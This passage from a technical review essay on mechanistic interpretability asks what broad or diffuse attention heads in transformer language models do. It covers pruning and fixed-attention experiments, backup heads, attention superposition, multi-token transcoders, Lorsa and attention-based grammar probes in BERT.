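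In the second stage, the best attention pattern gives more weight to words from the same topic. But the prediction depends only on the total weight each topic receives. As with the brackets, very different attention maps can therefore give equally good predictions. The head could concentrate on repetitions of a single word or spread its attention over the whole topic.

The theory relies on simplifications, such as infinitely long documents and topics that share no words, but trained models still show the preference it predicts. Li and colleagues sorted Wikipedia vocabulary into 100 topics, kept the words most typical of each, and found that average attention was higher between different words on the same topic than between words on different topics.

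| Model | Same-topic attention ÷ different-topic attention |
| --- | --- |
| BERT | 1.32 |
| ALBERT | 1.33 |
| BART | 1.35 |
| RoBERTa | 1.40 |
| ELECTRA | 2.14 |
| BERT before training | 1.00 |

The preference is real but mostly small, and in BERT the ratio fell to 1.22 when the comparison included less typical words. Suppose 20 tokens in a passage of 128 share a topic. They would receive 16% of the weight if attention were even and 20% if the ratio were 1.32. A head with that ratio would still look uninterpretable on an attention map. The ratios are averages, though, so individual heads may follow topics much more closely.

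## What happens when broad attention is removed

A broad average can carry a topic or a count, but a model may compute the average without needing it. Researchers have tested whether models need broad attention by removing or replacing it. In the most drastic experiment, they removed more than 99% of the attention connections in language models, which still predicted text almost as well. But they also retrained the models, which may have learned other ways to do what the removed connections did.

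### Retraining models to do without broad attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added an on-off gate to every pair of positions in each head of GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, two left-to-right models. The output of a head becomes

$$o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

where the gate *A<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 with probability σ(*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>*) and 0 otherwise. A closed gate removes one token's contribution without raising the weights of the others. If all the gates at a position close, the head adds nothing there. An ordinary head needs an attention sink to get close to this. In the retrained GPT-2, attention to the first token fell to about zero from the sixth layer on.

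Retraining minimised the number of open gates while holding the prediction error at a target. A multiplier set how much errors counted compared with open gates. It rose when the error was above the target and fell when it was below, so gates kept closing until the error reached the target. The target was 0.02 above the original error for GPT-2 and 0.04 above it for OLMo-7B, which raises perplexity by about 2% and 4% respectively.

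| Model | Length of texts (tokens) | Prediction error before → target | Connections left | Tokens attended to, per head and position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 64 | 3.48 → 3.50 | 0.22% | 0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 2.25 → 2.29 | 0.44% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | about equal | about 0.4% | 16 |

The last column follows from the percentages, assuming they refer to the pairs that a left-to-right model allows. It shows that, despite similar percentages, most heads in GPT-2 add nothing at most positions, while a head in the Llama model can still average over 16 tokens at every position. Draye and colleagues describe the Llama experiment as a preliminary test.

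The percentages also overstate how much attention the models lost. Since softmax weights are never exactly zero, even a head with 98% of its weight on one token starts with all its connections. If every head in GPT-2 attended to exactly one token per position, the model would use about 3% of its connections.

Still, GPT-2 can have hardly any broad attention left. The remaining connections of all 144 heads combined would not be enough for one head to attend to the whole text from every position. In OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 heads, they would be enough for four such heads. Draye and colleagues report only averages, so a few broad heads could have survived in OLMo-7B.

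They also trained two small transformers from scratch to add two-digit numbers, one with a penalty on open gates. Both gave correct sums. The ordinary model spread information about each digit over all positions in a way that was hard to read. In the penalized model, each digit of the answer attended to the two digits to be added, and the next layer fetched the carry when there was one. Ordinary training thus produced diffuse attention that addition does not need, so a broad pattern is weak evidence that a task requires broad attention.

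The retrained language models were also easier to analyse. To find the heads behind a behaviour, Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on it, kept the highest-ranked ones working, and froze the rest. When continuing a repeated string of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads to account for 90% of its preference for the right letter. The retrained version needed 9, most of which attended to one earlier token at a fixed distance. Across all tasks and both models, the retrained versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections.

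Draye and colleagues conclude that retraining reorganised the computation, so these 9 heads are not simply the essential part of the original 61. On two other tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after retraining. The connections that remained in a head matched the strongest ones in the original head only 5–10% of the time, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads.

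Reorganised focused heads could even compute an average over the whole text. Suppose a head in the first layer adds the previous position's vector to each position, which then holds the sum of two vectors. A head in the second layer reads from two positions back, which gives the sum of four, and heads in the next four layers read from 4, 8, 16 and 32 positions back. After six layers, the last of 64 positions holds the sum of all 64 vectors, although no head attended to more than one token at a time. This takes 321 connections, about half of what GPT-2 has left for a text of that length. Nobody has shown that the retrained models do this, but the example shows that a model without broad heads can still have information about the text as a whole.

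The long-text tests don't rule out a loss of such information either, because they involved finding a single hidden item, a task suited to focused attention. The retrained Llama model found the item about as often as the ordinary one, scoring 0.919 against 0.918 on one test and 0.922 against 0.925 on another. Counting scattered items or judging the topic of a long text would better test what broad attention contributes.

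The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to predict text with very little broad attention, at least in short texts, but not that the original models made no use of it. Draye and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that a hard limit on the number of attended tokens breaks an already trained model. This suggests that the model was using at least some of the attention that the limit removed.

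### Three explanations for a dispensable head

If a model still works without a head's usual attention pattern, the head may have contributed nothing, or it may have supplied a useful average whose exact weights hardly mattered. The exact weights may also have mattered, but retraining or another head made up for the loss.

Interventions on a trained model can help to separate these cases. The simplest is to set a head's output to zero. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, explain that many researchers now replace the output with its mean over many texts instead, because zeros can produce internal states that never occur in normal use. A third method leaves the value vectors of the current text alone and changes only the attention weights, either to equal ones or to the head's own average pattern. If no other head compensates, the effects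 on predictions should be as follows:

| Intervention | Idle head | Average matters, exact weights do not | Exact weights matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output set to zero | None | Worse | Worse |
| Output replaced by its mean over many texts | None | Worse | Worse |
| Attention weights fixed, value vectors kept | None | None | Worse |

Sometimes setting a head's output to zero harms the model's performance, but replacing it with its mean does not. The head's output is then much the same for every text, so the model depends on it but gets no information about the current text from it.

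### Keeping the average and fixing the weights

The most direct evidence on BERT comes from an experiment by Ramsauer and colleagues. Without retraining the model, they forced all the heads in one layer at a time to attend equally to every token, then measured how well BERT predicted masked words in about 500 texts. This change made almost no difference in the first layer, but it did more harm in higher layers and by far the most in the last ones.

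This result covers Boleda's head 1-1, because the experiment changed all 12 heads of the first layer at once, so no other head in that layer could have compensated by attending more selectively. The exact weights of head 1-1 seem to matter very little, but its average may still matter, because every head still produced one.

Ramsauer and colleagues then trained a smaller BERT whose first-layer heads had no queries or keys. For each position, a head learned only where to centre its attention and how widely to spread it, regardless of the words. For texts of 512 tokens, each head would need 1,024 learned numbers for this, compared with 98,304 in the standard BERT. The model learned about as quickly and performed nearly as well as one with ordinary heads, so in the first layer a fixed, position-based average was almost as good as attention that depends on the text.

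*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid et al., 2022) later extended the idea beyond the first layer. It replaced the attention weights of pretrained models like BERT with averages over many texts, and performance fell only a little.

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, applied fixed attention patterns to left-to-right models. They trained a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads on texts of 4,096 tokens, pausing halfway through to measure how much each head's attention pattern varied between texts. They then fixed the attention weights of the most stable heads at their average pattern and continued training. A fixed head still collected value vectors from the current text, but its attention weights depended only on token positions.

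The most stable heads were mostly broad. Of the 36 heads chosen (a quarter of all heads), two thirds were in the first four layers. Those heads had an entropy of 0.84 of the maximum, compared with 0.68 for the other heads in the same layers. At the 3,000th token, this is equivalent to attending evenly to about 810 tokens, compared with about 230 for the other heads. The chosen heads gave only 0.02% of their weight to the first token, so they were not sink heads.

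Fixing these 36 heads raised the final perplexity by only 0.8%. The choice of pattern made little difference. In a comparison of five kinds of fixed pattern, including one based on random preferences for certain positions and distances, the increases ranged from 0.66% to 0.78%. The model can therefore largely do without the exact weights of these heads if it has time to adapt.

Li and colleagues also compared fixing heads with removing them. The clearest differences appear when the intervention affects half of all heads:

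| Intervention halfway through training | Increase in final perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Most stable heads keep attending, with fixed weights | 2.5% |
| Most stable heads removed | 3.0% |
| Random heads in the same layers keep attending, with fixed weights | 3.6% |

The model gained half a percentage point from the fixed averages, the difference between the first two rows. The gain is real but small because the rest of the model could replace most of what the missing heads would have supplied. The third row shows that exact weights matter more in some heads than in others at the same depth.

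When the researchers fixed a quarter of the heads at the very end of training, perplexity rose by 8.2%, about ten times as much as when the model had time to adapt. By then, the model depended on the exact weights of even its most stable heads. This supports the same caution about the results of Draye and colleagues, who gave their models hundreds of thousands of training steps to adapt.

A milder version of this change did little damage to a larger model, Qwen3-4B, without further training. Fixing the 10% most stable heads lowered accuracy by an average of 0.37 percentage points over five tasks. Fixing more heads lowered accuracy further, and accuracy on such tasks is a less sensitive measure than perplexity.

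Li and colleagues got a more puzzling result when they trained their small models to look up values in lists of 8 pairs and then tested them on lists of 64. The model with fixed heads was right 54% of the time, compared with 26–29% for an ordinary model and two models with heads removed. Its advantage over the models with heads removed suggests that fixed averages can help even with looking things up. But the ordinary model had all its heads and did no better than those two, so the benefit must come partly from the fixed weights. Perhaps fixing the weights kept the heads from adapting too closely to short lists.

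### Removing broad heads altogether

The idea that models can do without most of their heads dates from 2019. According to Kadem and Zheng, in that year's *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel and colleagues removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed very little.

Voita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about translation models in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019). They gave each head a gate and trained the model to close as many gates as possible, much as Draye and colleagues later did for single connections. This removed 38 of the 48 heads that process the source sentence, with almost no drop in translation quality. The heads that remained longest tended to have recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or following a grammatical relation. The heads without a clear function were therefore the easiest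 to replace, although here too the model could adapt as they were removed.

Some heads in current models seem close to idle. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing more than 12% of heads left accuracy on MMLU within 1% of the original on average. Measuring the size of each head's output was the best way to find these heads. Looking for attention sinks would have found fewer than 5%, so attention weights are a poor guide to whether a head is idle. But a stable MMLU score can hide real damage, since the pruning by Sok and colleagues harmed text prediction far more than benchmark scores.

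In *ART*, Luo, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of broad heads in a modern chatbot. They ranked the heads in the first two layers of Qwen2.5-7B by how evenly each spread its attention. Masking a few of the most even heads had little effect on the answers and sometimes slightly improved them, but masking just one of the least even heads, which mostly attend to nearby tokens, made them much worse.

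They also swapped attention patterns between the two kinds of head, while each head kept its own value vectors. About a tenth of the heads in each of the two layers received new patterns, which is only four heads in total in Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on tests of truthfulness, logic and school mathematics.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Most even heads made local | Most local heads made even |
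| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 51.2 | 52.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LogiQA | 50.7 | 51.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 93.2 | 94.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 46.5 | 46.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, LogiQA | 38.8 | 40.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | 88.1 | 87.0 | 64.5 |

The changed models answered only 200 questions per test, so differences of one or two points mean little. On larger test sets, making the heads with the most evenly spread attention local raised the average scores of seven models by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that evenly spread attention contributes to false answers, but such small gains could have other causes.

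The losses in the last column are far too large to be due to chance. Local heads in these layers need their exact weights, because later layers cannot recover the preceding word from an average over the whole text. By contrast, the models still worked without the whole-text average of any few broad heads, but not when the researchers changed more of them. Accuracy peaked when about a tenth of the heads in each layer were changed and fell clearly at higher proportions.

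That limit may explain an apparent conflict with the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which masking four broad heads badly damaged Qwen3-0.6B. Three of those heads were among the 16 in the first layer, whereas Luo and colleagues changed 2 of 28 heads per layer. The first layer may need some heads that average over the text, but not any particular one.

Chen and colleagues' result does not show which part of the four heads' output mattered, because masking the heads removed both their averages and any contribution that is the same for every text. It would be easy to test whether the heads' exact weights matter by making them spread their attention evenly.

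### Backup heads and redundancy

Removing one head at a time can underestimate what heads do. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the same direction of the residual stream, and a later layer needs a total of at least 1. Removing either head leaves a total of 1, so the predictions stay the same and both heads appear to do nothing. Removing both leaves 0, and the function is lost. Kadem and Zheng point out that in such a case no single head has an importance of its own, because the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is still there.

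*Interpretability in the Wild* (2023) studies the GPT-2 small heads that complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that normally output the name, the model still gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John", because other heads began to output "Mary". These backup heads normally do little to produce the name, so a test that removes them one at a time, or measures how much they usually add to the output, could easily make them look idle.

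Removing specialised heads can also have little effect. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines heads that help models work out which meaning of an ambiguous word fits the context. In a model with 410 million parameters, removing these heads did more harm than removing comparison heads, but the effect was small, and it disappeared in the layer that represented the meanings best. The study suggests that the functions of heads overlap. If removing a head with a known function can have so little effect, then a small effect from removing a broad head is not evidence that the broad head has no function.

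The experiments on fixed weights show how misleading single-head tests can be for heads that are mostly broad. Li and colleagues measured the cost of fixing the most stable heads in three ways:

| Test | Increase in perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| One head at a time, on average | 0.06% |
| 36 heads together, at once | 5.1% |
| The same 36 heads, after further training | 0.7% |

If the effects of single heads added up, fixing 36 of them would degrade the model by about 2%. The actual degradation was more than twice that. This would be expected if the heads had been compensating for one another, but changing many heads together also moves the inputs to later layers further from those they were trained on, which could magnify the damage. Further training then removed most of the damage.

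Broad heads in the same layer are good candidates for this kind of redundancy. Heads that attend evenly to the same text average the same incoming vectors, so they differ only in what their OV circuits keep. If two of them keep overlapping information about the topic, a later layer can get it from either. A fair test would therefore remove all the broad heads in a layer together, compare this with giving them equal attention weights, and measure both effects before any retraining.

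## Whether one function is spread over several heads

Backup heads duplicate another head's job. Heads might also divide a job so that none of them does it alone. Each head could then look like a meaningless mixture, even though the group has a clear function.

The strongest version of this idea is attention superposition, the hypothesis that a layer spreads many elementary attention functions, or attentional features, over its heads so that it can have more features than heads. The hypothesis comes from work on neurons, where a layer can represent more features than it has neurons if only a few features are active at once. A function shared by two heads is not enough for superposition, because the layer may still have fewer functions than heads.

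### Toy models

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model in which two heads carry five attentional features. Each feature *f* has an attention pattern *A<sub>f</sub>*, which is a table of attention weights, and an OV matrix *W<sub>f</sub>*. Both are random, with most entries set to zero. For a text *X* made of random vectors, the correct output is the sum of *A<sub>f</sub> X W<sub>f</sub>* over the five features, with negative numbers set to zero.

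The toy model receives the five patterns but has to combine them into two heads. For each feature it learns a pair of numbers, *m<sub>f</sub>*, which determines how much of the feature goes into each head. The same numbers mix the patterns and the OV matrices. If we multiply everything out, the two heads together produce

$$\sum_{f}\sum_{g}\,(m_f\cdot m_g)\;A_f\,X\,W_g$$

When *f* and *g* are the same feature, the term moves that feature's information along its own pattern. All other terms are interference, which moves one feature's information along another's pattern. Interference disappears only if the pairs are perpendicular, and at most two pairs can be perpendicular in two dimensions. After training, the five pairs formed an arrangement much like the one known from neurons, where five features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. In a pentagon of pairs with length 1, each feature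 keeps its full strength and interferes with the others at strengths of 0.31 and −0.81.

The model can tolerate interference as long as the interfering terms are usually zero. Superposition mostly did not appear when the OV matrices were filled with non-zero numbers.

If one corner of the pentagon lies exactly on the first head, that head's attention pattern is

$$A_1+0.31\,A_2-0.81\,A_3-0.81\,A_4+0.31\,A_5$$

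When one head combines five sharp attention patterns, the resulting pattern covers many tokens for no visible reason. Superposition could therefore make a head look broad even if every function it takes part in is sharp.

But the toy model avoids the main difficulty for a real head, which has to produce its pattern with a softmax and so cannot give a token negative weight. The toy model's output also depends only on the angles between the pairs, so rotating the pentagon changes both heads' patterns without changing the output, and nothing in the model ties a feature to a particular head. The patterns of real heads cannot be rotated freely in this way, because each head applies its own softmax.

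An earlier toy model does use the softmax. It has two heads and reads a sequence of numbers in which two positions contain signals from 1 to 4. It has to name the pair, whatever the order. Each head learns a ranking of the signals and gives nearly all its attention to the highest-ranked one present. If the signals are 3 and 4, the heads do the following:

| Head | Ranking | Attends to | Pairs it supports |
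| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3 | 3 with 3, 4 or 1 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 4 with 4, 3 or 2 |

Head 0 can rule out a 2 because it would have attended to the 2 instead. The pair of 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads support, so the model gives the right answer even though neither head could identify the pair alone. Both heads attend sharply, so a function can be spread over several heads without any of them being broad.

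However, this model had enough heads, since a single head with at least four dimensions can learn the same task. It is easy to mistake an unfamiliar division of labour between heads for superposition. Another early toy model, built to show superposition, turned out to divide its task neatly between two heads in a way its designers had not expected.

### Multi-token transcoders

In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, reported a search for attentional features in a language model with 18 layers. They trained a second network, called a multi-token transcoder, to predict what one layer does from the layer's input. In the version that predicts the output of the attention heads, it works in four steps:

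1. At each token *j*, an encoder reads the residual stream and computes how active each of 100,000 features is. Training penalises activity, so most features are inactive at most tokens.
2. Each feature *f* has a fixed list of numbers, λ<sub>fh</sub>, one for each original head *h*. These numbers combine the attention patterns of the original heads into a pattern for that feature.
3. The feature's activity *a<sub>jf</sub>* moves along this pattern to each receiving token *i*.
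4. At the receiving token, a decoder turns the activities into vectors and adds them up.

The activity that arrives at token *i* is

$$b_{if}=\sum_j\Big(\sum_h \lambda_{fh}\,\alpha^{h}_{ij}\Big)\,a_{jf}$$

The λs can be negative, so one head's attention can cancel another's. Many of the resulting features had clear patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Many others performed induction: finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting whatever followed it. The induction features had similar λs and relied mainly on heads already known for induction.

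Jermyn and colleagues then allowed each feature to use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues call the result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition and ask readers to treat their report as preliminary.

I think the result supports shared functions more than superposition. Suppose three heads do exactly the same job. The full transcoder can describe them with one active feature, while the restricted version needs three, even though the layer has fewer functions than heads.

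The result still matters for broad heads, because combining heads can turn broad patterns into a sharp one. Take two heads that attend to the same four tokens:

| Pattern | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Effective tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 × A − 2 × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose head A's OV circuit writes some property with strength 3 and head B's writes the same property with strength −2. Together, the two heads then move that property from token 1 alone, even though each head's attention is almost as broad as it could be. Some of the breadth that researchers see may therefore be an artefact of analysing each head separately.

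Another experiment by Jermyn and colleagues suggests that a head may also look broad because researchers are tracking the wrong property. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large set, and moved each of its features through a single head. The features were often polysemantic or attended broadly. The ordinary single-head transcoder was easier to read, so the restriction to one head cannot be the whole reason. Unlike the transcoder's training, the autoencoder's training did not take into account how attention would move the features.

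BERT's head 1-1 is unlikely to be part of a sharp function spread over several heads that matters much for predicting masked words. Uniform attention would destroy such a function. The combined pattern of heads A and B, for example, would become 0.25 for every token. But when Ramsauer and colleagues made attention uniform throughout BERT's first layer, the model's performance barely dropped.

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for functions spread across layers. They trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and it used about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They regard this as significant evidence of such functions, but I find it hard to interpret. The residual stream carries much of the same information to both layers, so a joint autoencoder could use fewer active features even if the two layers used that information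 for unrelated purposes.

### Replacing the heads with thousands of small units

A multi-token transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, a replacement that learns its own patterns. Lorsa imitates an attention layer with thousands of very small heads, which the paper calls attention units. Jermyn and colleagues had tried a similar replacement and got messy results, which they blamed mainly on the training set-up.

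A Lorsa unit reads a single number from each token, averages these numbers using its attention weights, and writes the result along one fixed direction:

$$z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(x_j\cdot w_v)\qquad\qquad \text{output}_i=z_i\,w_o$$

At each token, only the units with the largest *z* contribute to the output.

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Active units per token | Separate QK circuits per layer |
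| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 | 256 |

To find out where the units come from, He and colleagues estimated how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributes to each unit, then counted the heads needed to account for 90% of a unit. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and a quarter needed three or more. The paper's main text puts the share of units spread over several heads at about 25%, which matches the detailed figures only if units with two heads are not counted as spread.

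A unit can be spread over two heads that a researcher could have understood individually without Lorsa. For example, one unit predicts "you" by induction and draws almost equally on two heads in the same layer, both of which are known to perform induction.

The units most relevant to broad attention are in Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues found one that picks out words about the presidency and passes them on to all later tokens in the passage. Others do the same for alcohol addiction, dynamical systems, medication instructions and terms of service. They suggest that these units keep a topic available so that the model keeps using suitable words and constructions.

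These units show that long-distance attention can have semantic content that people recognise. Their attention is wide in that many later tokens attend to a few keywords, unlike BERT's head 1-1, where a single position attends to many words at once.

He et al. identified the topics by plotting each token's contribution to *z*, which is its attention weight multiplied by the number the unit reads from it. A unit could therefore produce the same kind of plot either by attending mostly to words related to the presidency, or by attending evenly to the whole passage and reading a number near zero from every unrelated word. In the second case, it would be a broad average that carries a topic, as in Li, Li and Risteski's model of topic learning. We can't determine from the plots which of these the units are doing, but both would put the topic into the residual stream.

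The evidence has other gaps. He and colleagues found the topic units by browsing, and they hypothesize the units' function without testing it by removing them. They measured the spread over original heads only in Pythia, so each topic unit in Llama could come from a single head.

Several smaller units can still share one function, even when each has a simple description. When Llama reads "36 + 62 =", three units fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions, so the units identify the number together.

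Another technical limit of Lorsa is that its units share QK circuits in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama, so all units in a group have the same attention pattern. As He and colleagues acknowledge, such a group is almost identical to an ordinary head with a sparsity constraint. They wanted smaller, separate QK circuits, but the imitation became much worse when the circuits were smaller than those in the original heads.

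Learning new attention patterns also improves the imitation only slightly. In one comparison, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when it learned its own QK circuits, and 12.4% when it had to keep those of the original heads, so that each unit used the attention pattern of a single head. Most of Lorsa's accuracy therefore does not depend on finding patterns that cut across heads.

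Most of the units are also inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) traces part of this problem to the way training starts. It matches each group of units to one original head and starts the group in the directions that head uses, which sharply reduced the number of inactive units and improved the imitation. The original heads are thus a better starting point than random numbers, even for a method meant to go beyond them.

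Finally, Lorsa leaves some of each layer's output unexplained. Its errors correlate with those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer, so both methods may be missing the same things. The unexplained part can be large. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports only that its replacement layers explain more than 60% of the variance, with lower values for Lorsa in the middle layers. If diffuse heads contribute mainly to the unexplained part, Lorsa will reveal little about them.

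The group behind Lorsa has nevertheless put it to practical use in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, which lets anyone trace computations in Qwen3-1.7B through Lorsa units.

### The search for a confirmed example

In *HeadVis*, a May 2026 paper presenting a tool for inspecting heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they suspected attention superposition but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". A year earlier, *Progress on Attention*, which shares three authors with *HeadVis*, reported "significant evidence of attention superposition". The two statements are compatible because the earlier evidence was mostly a comparison of how well two kinds of transcoder fit a layer. Nobody has yet shown in detail how several heads carry a particular function in superposition.

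Luger and colleagues say they would be convinced by a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. The heads that jointly track line length do not qualify, because each makes sense on its own. By that standard, Lorsa's "you" unit does not qualify either. They would also be convinced by a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads that all appear to be doing something else when strongly active. They doubt that existing toy models, including Anthropic's, capture anything that happens in real heads.

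They argue that a head can be polysemantic, meaning it has several functions, without any superposition. This weakens a common argument for superposition, in which He and colleagues count such heads as evidence by analogy with neurons. A neuron can write only along one direction, so if it has two functions, later layers need other neurons to tell which one is active. A head with 64 dimensions, however, can write two functions along different directions, and later layers can read them separately. Luger and colleagues found a head with three unrelated behaviours and do not know whether superposition is involved.

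The number of Lorsa units is also poor evidence that a layer has more functions than heads. Each unit can write along only one direction, so a function that moves many kinds of information has to be split across several units. Lorsa has separate induction units for "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian. An ordinary induction head may handle all of these with one rule: copy whatever followed the current token last time.

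In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published the day after HeadVis, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) gave stronger evidence that heads share functions. They split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces. Training favoured pieces such that only a few matter for any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination. A piece can span all six heads of a layer. In the second of the four layers, which they studied most closely, no query or key piece was confined to one head.

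One head in that layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Most of the other heads also attend to recent tokens, but less strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query piece and one key piece produce much of this attention across the layer. When they removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads where it had been strong. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

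The heads read largely different parts of the residual stream, so together they may move more information about the previous token than one head could. Each head has only 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has 768. A function may therefore be spread over several heads because one head has too few dimensions for it, even when there are enough heads for each function to have its own.

The same query piece also pairs with a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words, and together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Some heads attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and one attends to boundaries much further back.

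A more specific grammatical behaviour was less spread out. When the model reads a verb such as "is" or "seems", one query piece directs attention to an earlier "it", "there" or "here". This happens mainly in one head and less in a second, which fits Boleda's view that small parts of a network handle grammar. The detector is crude and sometimes connects the verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

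Bushnaq and colleagues do not present these results as superposition, since the layer might not perform more computations than it has heads. The previous-token behaviour would not meet Luger and colleagues' standard either, since it is easy to see in a single head.

The decomposition is also incomplete. With only the pieces that the method marked as important for each input, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. All three behaviours involve attention to particular kinds of token or to recent tokens, so they provide no direct evidence about heads that average over a whole text.

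## What current tools can read in an unclear head

A head whose function nobody can describe may still carry grammatical or semantic information that researchers have not learned to read. Boleda relies on something like this when she takes broad heads to suggest properties that are harder to interpret. Current tools find readable content in many heads whose attention maps look meaningless. But several of these tools work best on heads that attend strongly to a few words, and researchers have rarely applied them specifically to broad heads.

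### Present, recoverable and used

The claim that a head holds unread information about a property can mean three things. The information may be present, meaning that the head's output differs whenever the property differs. A probe may be able to recover it. Or the model may use it, so that changing it would change the model's predictions.

If a head writes 1 in some direction for past-tense texts and 0 for other texts, a probe can recover the tense perfectly, even if the model never uses it because no later layer reads from that direction.

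A linear probe can also miss information that the model can use. Suppose a head writes two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and a sentence is a question exactly when the two numbers are equal. A linear probe can only add up weighted inputs and compare the sum with a threshold, so it gets at most three of the four combinations right. A feed-forward network in the next layer can get all four right and use the result. The failure of a simple probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

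A probe's success is also hard to interpret. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) point out that a probe's accuracy depends on the type of probe and the data, and may reflect what the probe has memorised. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, produced a rich catalogue of information present in models. The survey adds that researchers still need to consider carefully what the presence of this information implies. Only an intervention on the model can establish that it uses the information.

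The output of a broad head may not contain the information we want to read from it. A head in BERT's first layer that averages almost evenly over all the tokens loses nearly all word order, so no tool could recover from its output who bit whom in "the dog bit the man."

### Grammar in BERT's attention weights

Clark and colleagues tested how much grammar their probe could recover from the attention weights of all of BERT's heads together. For each word *j*, the simpler version of the probe estimates how likely every other word *i* is to govern it:

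$$p(i\mid j)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_k \big(w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij}+u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\big)\Big)$$

Here α<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> is head *k*'s attention weight from word *i* to word *j*. The probe learns only two numbers per head, *w<sub>k</sub>* and *u<sub>k</sub>*, or 288 in all. In the fuller version, these numbers vary with the two words, so the probe can rely on the determiner head for "the" and on other heads for other words.

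| Method | Correct governing words |
| --- | --- |
| Always choose the next word to the right | 26% |
| Best single head | 34.5% |
| Probe with word vectors and attention from a BERT with random weights | 30% |
| Network with word vectors and distances, no attention | 58% |
| Probe with attention only | 61% |
| Probe with attention and word vectors | 77% |

The control with random weights kept BERT's trained word and position vectors but replaced everything else with random numbers. It scored only 30%, so the grammar cannot be recovered by the probe from word vectors alone, and the 77% score depends on what BERT's attention learned in training.

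However, heads with random weights probably attend almost evenly, so this control would have little information about the distance between words. Trained heads provide plenty of it, since nine of BERT's heads give more than half of their weight to the next or previous word. Words and distances are enough to reach 58%, so the clearest evidence of further grammatical information is the 19-point gap between that score and 77%.

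The probe can get very little information from heads that attend evenly. If head *k* gives every word the same weight, its terms in the formula are the same for every candidate *i*, and they cancel when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. A broad head with slight preferences could still contribute. Suppose it gives 0.012 of its weight to the governing word and 0.008 to each of the others. With a *u<sub>k</sub>* of 500, this difference would make the governing word 7.4 times as likely as any other word. Clark and colleagues did not report which heads the probe relied on, and it is unknown whether BERT's later layers amplify such differences as the probe can.

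The probe also ignores the value vectors. A separate probe on BERT's internal vectors scored 80% on a related measure. Clark and colleagues took this to suggest that the vectors hold little more syntax than the attention weights. If so, the first probe misses little of BERT's grammar. But the comparison is rough, because the second probe used only one layer and ignored the direction of each link.

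Clark and colleagues also suggest that there may be little to explain in some of the heads they could not interpret, because these heads may have little effect on the model's performance.

### Describing heads from their weights

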